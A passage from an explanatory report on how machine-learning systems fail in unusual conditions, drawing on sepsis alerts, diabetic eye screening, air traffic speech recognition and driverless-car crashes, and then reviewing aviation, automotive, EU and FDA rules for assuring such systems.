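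The missing surgical patients can explain only part of the increase. If a hospital has 1,000 patients and 90 trigger an alert, keeping 350 patients who never trigger alerts at home raises the share from 9% to about 14% (90/650), but the number of alerts stays the same. The rest of the increase must come from the patients who were in the hospital. The count doesn't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong, since COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis. The burden on nurses was similar whether or not the alerts were correct, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched them off in April 2020.

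The alerts that overloaded staff during the pandemic were already unreliable before it. The same group of researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from before the pandemic. At a threshold of the kind recommended, it raised an alert in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the alerts were correct. Its AUROC was 63%, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own documentation.

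Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) suggest a reason. The model's AUROC was 87% over whole hospital stays, but it fell to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model seems to have relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Such a model can do well in a retrospective test and still add little to what staff already know. In 2022 Epic revised its model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

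### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and a photograph of the back of the eye shows the damage early. Google developed a network to grade these photographs, and in Google's tests on stored images it compared favourably with human graders. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when nurses used it in 11 clinics in Thailand.

Google had designed the system to reject any photograph too poor to grade reliably. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Images that were abnormal for the model were routine in the clinics because of ordinary working conditions. A good photograph needs a dark room, so that the pupil opens wide, but only two of the clinics had a screening room they could darken. Others took photographs in rooms where patients were also having different checks.

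Rejecting ungradable images protected patients from unreliable grades, but it also caused problems. The study's rules required nurses to refer these patients to a specialist, who could be far away, and some patients would have had to take a day off work even though their eyes might be healthy. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images that they could see well enough to judge. Slow internet connections also delayed results, since the clinics had to upload each image.

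The researchers changed the procedure without changing the model. An eye specialist would review the rejected image and the patient's records before deciding whether the patient had to travel.

In a larger, later study, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) analysed the screening of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system was 94.7% accurate and caught 91.4% of the cases that threatened a patient's sight. Specialists checked its results. The screening still led to the referral of 31.5% of patients, for reasons that included poor eyesight and ungradable images as well as disease. A health service with few specialists needs to know the referral rate as well as the accuracy.

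### Accents and noise in air traffic control

The aviation evidence comes from tests, not accidents. EASA's MLEAP project applies a 10% limit on word errors to every accent and noise level, and its speakers include people with French and Chinese accents.

Systems can reach that figure on average. In a competition that Airbus organised in 2018, which used recordings with mostly French-accented English, the best of 22 teams had a word error rate of 7.62%. However, teams also had to identify the call sign in each message, which shows which aircraft the message is for. The best score on this task was only about 82%, on a scale that combines missed and wrongly reported call signs and where 100% is perfect. A transcript that meets the target can still contain a wrong call sign, just as it can contain a wrong flight level.

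Accents alone may be manageable. Juan Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues (2020) trained a speech recogniser on more than 170 hours of air traffic speech from several sources and got an average error rate of 7.75% on four collections. They report that accents had less effect as training data grew.

An average error rate is a poor guide to how a speech recogniser handles an unfamiliar accent and a noisy channel together. Suppose it gets 5% of words wrong for a familiar accent on a clear channel, 8% when only the accent is unfamiliar and 9% when only the channel is noisy, and that each of these rates is acceptable. With both an unfamiliar accent and a noisy channel, the error rate is 12% if the two effects add and 14.4% if they multiply.

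| | Share of messages | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar accent, clear channel | 60% | 5% |
| Unfamiliar accent, clear channel | 15% | 8% |
| Familiar accent, noisy channel | 15% | 9% |
| Unfamiliar accent, noisy channel | 10% | 14.4% |
| All messages | 100% | 7.0% |

These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that the effects of accent and noise multiply, because a listener can usually work out an unfamiliar vowel from the consonants around it, and noise tends to hide the consonants. To meet a target that holds "regardless" of accent and noise, a manufacturer has to report each combination separately, with enough speakers in each.

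### Where the failures lay

The table separates what each system recognised from what failed afterwards.

| Case | Did the system recognise the input? | What else failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Detected it early but never as a pedestrian | Discarded history, delayed braking, distracted operator, weak supervision |
| San Francisco | Yes, until the Nissan hit her | Pulling over after the collision, disclosure to regulators |
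| School buses, autumn 2025 | Apparently, since the cars stopped or slowed | The rule about blocking priority vehicles |
| School bus, January 2026 | Stopped, but asked for confirmation | The remote assistant's answer |
| Flooded road | Yes | Slowing instead of stopping |
| Sepsis alerts | The measurements were probably correct | A learned link that didn't suit the new patients, too many alerts |
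| Eye photographs | Recognised them as ungradable | Unsuitable rooms, automatic referral |

Better recognition would not have helped the car in San Antonio, but it might have prevented the death in Tempe, because the software could predict the path of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. Merely adding photographs of people pushing bicycles to Uber's training data would probably have made the label change less often, but the software would still have discarded the next unfamiliar object's history whenever its label changed.

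In three of the driving cases, the software lost information about a person it had already detected. Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions, Cruise's lost track of a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away, and Waymo's apparently stopped following an officer's directions once the officer was out of view. Most tests and proofs for perception models consider one image at a time, and in a single image a hidden officer looks the same as no officer. To find such faults, engineers need image sequences in which something important disappears from view and the system should respond as though it were still there.

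Training in the narrow sense was the clearest cause of the sepsis model's problems and contributed to the unstable labels in Tempe. In most of the other cases, people had written a rule, such as pulling over after a collision or clearing the way for a bus, that was sensible in common situations but dangerous in the one that occurred.

### Were these corner cases?

Companies often describe such events as too rare to anticipate. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "edge case" when justifying the decision to keep the fleet on the road. Koopman argues that such judgements do nothing to prevent the next crash, and that developers' sense of what is reasonable shouldn't override methodical safety engineering.

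Much of the disagreement comes from how specifically each side describes the event. It is very rare for one car to throw a pedestrian in front of another, but much less rare for a car to lose track of a person after a collision. A rule that the car must not move until someone has established where everyone is would cover both cases, and engineers could have written it without foreseeing this particular crash. Cruise did have a reason not to, because its stranded cars had repeatedly blocked streets and emergency vehicles, and the public had complained. That makes the decision a trade-off between two known risks and weakens the claim that nobody could have foreseen the event.

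The claim that the input was rare is even weaker for the Tempe crash. Test operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it with motorised dummies on a closed course. Its software, however, assigned no goal to such pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The bicycle, the darkness and the distracted operator made the combination unusual, but the software lacked a requirement to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, which Uber knew was common.

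Waymo's record on foreseeing unusual conditions is mixed. It attributed the recall over closed freeway lanes to unusual circumstances, but AutoSpies counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In July, Waymo had also filed a recall over freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), and in 2025 it had included construction as a category when collecting rare driving situations for researchers. In San Antonio, crews had pulled another empty Waymo car out of high water on 4 April, 16 days before the creek swept one away. Waymo runs more than half a million trips a week, so it can expect a one-in-a-million event about every two weeks. However, although school buses were foreseeable, an interaction between a new prediction method and an old courtesy rule is hard to foresee in detail.

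However, the critics have the benefit of hindsight. Before the flood, engineers had thousands of foreseeable conditions to consider and couldn't test them all equally. It is fairer to judge a company by whether it had a specific warning and how it responded. By that standard, the case against Uber is strong. The case against Waymo over the flood is moderate, because 16 days is a short time to change and validate software, though the restriction it introduced on 20 April took less than a day.

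### What published incidents leave out

These cases are a biased sample, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Recalls don't count the times a car stopped correctly for a school bus or passed one without being recorded. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation after a media report about a single car. Austin's buses have cameras on their stop arms, which helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from there.

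Driverless taxis also attract more attention than other systems. Hospitals rarely publish what happens when an alert fails, and the sepsis and eye studies exist because the hospitals or developers employed researchers who wanted to find out. A model in a small hospital might have performed worse in 2020 without anyone measuring it.

A system with a good overall safety record can still fail seriously in particular situations. According to Waymo's own figures for 170 million driverless miles, reported by the Los Angeles Times, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Even if that is correct, it is an average over the roads and weather in which Waymo chose to drive, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are on flooded roads or when officers are directing traffic.

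Past incidents can also be a poor guide to the next one. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents with its cars in automated mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and none involved the test car hitting a pedestrian. Ranking Uber's risks by these incidents would have given rear-end collisions priority over pedestrian collisions like the one in Tempe.

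## What do standards and regulators require?

Regulators have to decide in advance how much evidence is enough to approve a system. European aviation has the most detailed proposals for machine learning, set out in a concept paper that EASA published in March 2024. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Developers can already use it to prepare for an approval, and EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

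### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers traditionally picture development as a V. They work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. For machine learning, EASA joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, developers specify the task, collect data, train a model and verify it. In the second V, they convert the model for the aircraft's hardware and verify the result. The rest of the system still follows the ordinary V.

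These objectives bear most directly on unusual inputs:

| Objective | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|
| DA-03 | The ODD's parameters and ranges, with edge cases, corner cases, infeasible corner cases, inliers, outliers and novelties identified |
| LM-11 | An analysis of the learning algorithm's stability |
| LM-12 | Tests of the trained model's stability across the whole ODD |
| LM-13 | Tests of the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions |
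| IMP-06 | Evidence that conversion has not damaged the model's properties |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | The stability and robustness tests again, on the inference model |
| DM-08, LM-16 and IMP-12 | A final check that the data and the tests cover what they should |

EASA's objective LM-02 requires developers to choose measures of stability and robustness, and to decide which values are acceptable, before training. The disturbances in a stability test must be typical of the operational design domain (ODD), but EASA gives no numerical limits because the right limit depends on the application. Experts must also review the ODD's parameters and ranges.

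EASA wants the trained model tested on cases from inside the ODD, out-of-distribution cases and adversarial cases, but for the inference model it mentions only the first two. If conversion made a model easier to attack, the developer would therefore have to detect the change under IMP-06, which is possible only if resistance to attack was on the list of properties to preserve.

### One corner case, from requirement to aircraft

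Suppose the runway team takes low sun and rain through this process. The figures are invented, but the records follow EASA's objectives.

| Stage | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Requirements (DA-03, DA-04) | Low sun with rain is a corner case and needs 2,000 training images and 500 test images, with each test image from a different approach |
| Data (DM-06, DM-07) | The origin of every image, the number for each combination of conditions, and a check that training and test data share no approach |
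| Limits (LM-02) | A failure rate below 1% in this corner case, at 95% confidence; no predicted runway corner may move more than five pixels when noise changes the brightness by two levels |
| Learning algorithm (LM-11) | Ten retrainings with different seeds and some images left out, with failure rates on validation images between 0.1% and 0.5% |
| Trained model, stability (LM-12) | Twenty noisy copies of each test image, with a largest shift of four pixels |
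| Trained model, robustness (LM-13) | One failure on the 500 test images, plus separate results for snow, heavy rain and adversarial images |
| Inference model (IMP-06, IMP-08 to IMP-10) | The same tests on the aircraft's computer, with three failures |

One failure in 500 puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.95% with 95% confidence, so the trained model passes. With three failures, the upper bound rises to about 1.5%, so the inference model fails. The team finds that the conversion cut off the strong signals that glare produces, so they widen the range of numbers the converted model can store.

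The team then needs new test images, because it has already used these 500 to correct the model. At an airport with 200 landings a day, about one landing a day is in low sun and rain, so collecting images from 500 new approaches would take 500 days, or 50 days at ten such airports. Simulation would be faster, but EASA would ideally like the test set to be real data, with artificial data added where appropriate.

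The test data also have to be both complete and representative. A set that follows the ODD's distribution would need 100,000 images to include 500 of this corner case. If the team has only 10,000 other images, the corner case makes up almost 5% of the set instead of 0.5%. The team could report accuracy on the corner case separately and weight it by the corner case's true frequency when calculating the average.

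### The proposed aviation rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. They are meant to apply the requirements of the EU AI Act to aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A planned second proposal would connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

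EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be. It would also forbid a certified system to keep learning in operation. Developers would instead retrain the model separately and release each new version through a documented change process. This should make it easier to catch an update that breaks something, as one did with Waymo's cars and school buses, but it would also delay fixes for newly discovered corner cases.

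The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to any wording that might give AI systems even limited authority over operations. It wants AI certified to the same standards as other equipment and considers systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach a decision. It also warns that a system at the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) may produce a fabricated answer without alerting the crew. EASA's monitoring proposals address this danger, but they depend on detectors that often miss unfamiliar inputs.

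The 2024 paper defined AI as technology that produces outputs for objectives set by people. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, defines it as technology that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, for explicit or implicit objectives. The runway model fits both definitions. The change in scope may matter more. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user is remote or absent. In such operations, handing control to a pilot on board may no longer be possible.

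Industry is writing the detailed methods. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for a joint standard on aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. That month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) tries another approach, called "overarching properties", on a system at the highest assurance level, which applies when a failure could be catastrophic. Developers argue that they have specified the right behaviour, that the system does what they specified, and that anything else it does is harmless. These arguments replace a fixed list of activities. The third claim is especially hard to support for a neural network, because the network has no separate part for handling unforeseen inputs that engineers could inspect.

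### Known and unknown hazards on the road

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with cars that cause harm although no component has failed. Engineers sort the situations a car may meet into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car handles the situation safely in tests | Area 2: engineers know that the car may behave dangerously |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has considered the situation, but the car would cope | Area 3: nobody knows that the car would behave dangerously |

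The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. For area 2, engineers look for the conditions that trigger the dangerous behaviour, test the car in them, and then improve the system or restrict its use. Waymo restricted use after the San Antonio flood.

To shrink area 3, engineers drive long distances, vary conditions at random and search in simulators. When they discover a dangerous situation, it moves from area 3 to area 2. Once they have fixed the fault and tested the fix, the situation moves to area 1. A software update can reverse this progress by turning a familiar situation into an unrecognised hazard, as Waymo's did with school buses.

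Nobody can measure area 3 directly, so a manufacturer sets an acceptable level of risk and derives a validation target from it, such as a number of hours without a dangerous event. If there are very many kinds of danger, each of them rare, a falling rate of surprises on the road is better evidence of safety than a long list of repairs.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI in vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, trace them to the data, and analyse how errors in the data or the model could cause harm. They then set out the evidence in an argument, which they keep up to date while the cars are in use. The document sets no general pass threshold for corner cases. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement than a full ISO standard.

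Neither ISO document is law in itself. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, sets binding requirements for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. They must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. As first adopted, the regulation made this precise for a slower car that cuts in. If the cut-in is visible early enough, the system has to avoid a collision when the time left before impact is more than

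v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. At a difference of 10 metres per second this comes to about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. A tester can check such a rule, but only because someone foresaw the manoeuvre.

An EU regulation of 2022 on fully automated vehicles suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show by driving alone that it meets this limit. The text that a UN working party approved in January 2026 for a broader regulation on automated driving therefore combines several kinds of evidence. Manufacturers have to present a safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough), undergo an audit of their safety management, pass track and road tests, and report on safety in service.

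### The EU AI Act and medical updates

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout the system's life. They must make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for example with backup plans. Where appropriate, they must also guard against manipulated training data and adversarial inputs.

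The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into certain regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment was in force by late July 2026.

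Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own approval laws. Legislators must take its requirements into account when they write rules under those laws, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. Where Article 15 does apply directly, the word "appropriate" leaves much undecided. A hospital triage program might be 99% accurate overall but fail on most patients with a rare combination of symptoms. Whether such a program satisfies Article 15 will probably depend on technical standards and on what the provider has promised.

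US medical-device rules impose a more concrete duty on updates. Under guidance the Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can have planned changes to a model authorised in advance. The plan must describe the changes, the data and tests for each new version, and the risks. For example, the maker of an eye-screening system might plan to retrain it for a new camera and commit to withholding the new version if it misses more disease in photographs from the old camera than the current version does. Authorisation covers only the changes in the plan, so fixing an unforeseen failure may still require a new review.

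### Whole domains and partial evidence

The aviation objectives require more than current methods can deliver. LM-12 requires stability tests that cover the whole ODD, and DM-08 requires test data that cover it too. But EASA acknowledges that formal methods appear limited to local evaluations, which for a camera can mean checking the effect of faint noise on one image at a time.

Objective LM-04 asks for a numerical limit on the generalisation gap. One classical formula that EASA cites is

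gap < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the type of model is, and 1 − δ is the confidence. With 10,000 examples, 95% confidence and a modest d of 1,000, the limit is 55 percentage points. EASA concedes that such limits are often too loose for neural networks and suggests using a large test set instead. If the runway model makes 1,000 errors on 100,000 test images, its failure rate is below about 1.05% with 95% confidence. But this is still an average, so it sets no limit for low sun and rain.

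The final checks are more specific. LM-16 and IMP-12 call for an evaluation of performance that covers all pairs of ODD parameters. Take again an ODD with ten parameters of five values each, and suppose that developers want 300 tests of every combination, enough to show a failure rate below 1% if none fails. Because one test covers many combinations at once, the smallest conceivable test sets are these:

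| Combinations covered | Number of combinations | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of values | 1,125 | 7,500 |
| Triples of values | 15,000 | 37,500 |
| All ten values together | 9,765,625 | 2.9 billion |

Testing every pair of values is feasible, unlike testing every combination. Pair tests can also reveal failures that need three values. If three values together always make the model fail, and the tests of each pair are spread evenly over the other conditions, the model will fail a fifth of the tests of each pair among the three. A failure that needs six particular values would probably not appear in the 7,500 tests.

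Developers can shrink the domain by excluding what cannot happen. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried this on VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. They divided relative altitude into 100 bands, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60. These three variables alone give 192,000 combinations, many of which pose no danger. For example, if each aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, the vertical gap can shrink by only about 530 feet in five seconds, so two aircraft 1,500 feet apart vertically five seconds before their closest approach can't collide. Such constraints removed about 60% of the space, and the method lists every remaining combination that no test has reached.

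Coverage is complete in this method when each remaining combination contains at least one test. Stefani and colleagues stress that complete coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it, since a single test near a fault may not reveal it. The method also suits VerticalCAS because the system has few inputs and they follow simple physics. For a camera, no equation identifies which combinations of glare, rain and worn paint are harmless. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, there was still no comprehensive process that met both EASA's completeness and representativeness requirements.

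Regulators respond partly by limiting how much depends on the evidence. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that the effort should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system. It suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how they will detect declining performance in service. It adds that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. This approach is a reasonable way to gain experience with systems that only advise a pilot, but it does not establish what would justify giving them more authority.

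Authorities accept conventional aircraft software because engineers have followed a strict process, traced each piece of code to a requirement and tested it. They can't rely on statistical proof, because a catastrophic failure has to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours and no manufacturer can fly three billion hours to demonstrate that. EASA's W-shaped process extends this approach to machine learning, but the analogy is weaker for a neural network. A reviewer can check how developers chose the data and ran the training but can't trace an individual parameter to a requirement. Good records show that the team looked for failures in low sun and rain, but they provide less evidence about conditions that nobody listed.

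Vehicle developers often answer with a safety case that combines several incomplete kinds of evidence. NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for automated driving, describes starting from the operational design domain, identifying malfunctions, environmental triggers and known performance limits, then assigning safety measures such as redundancy and monitoring. If a model misses one obstacle in 100 and a radar check misses one in 1,000, together they miss one in 100,000, provided their failures are independent. In heavy rain, however, both may fail at once. Developers therefore need evidence from corner cases to support the combined figure, but they have the fewest tests for those cases.
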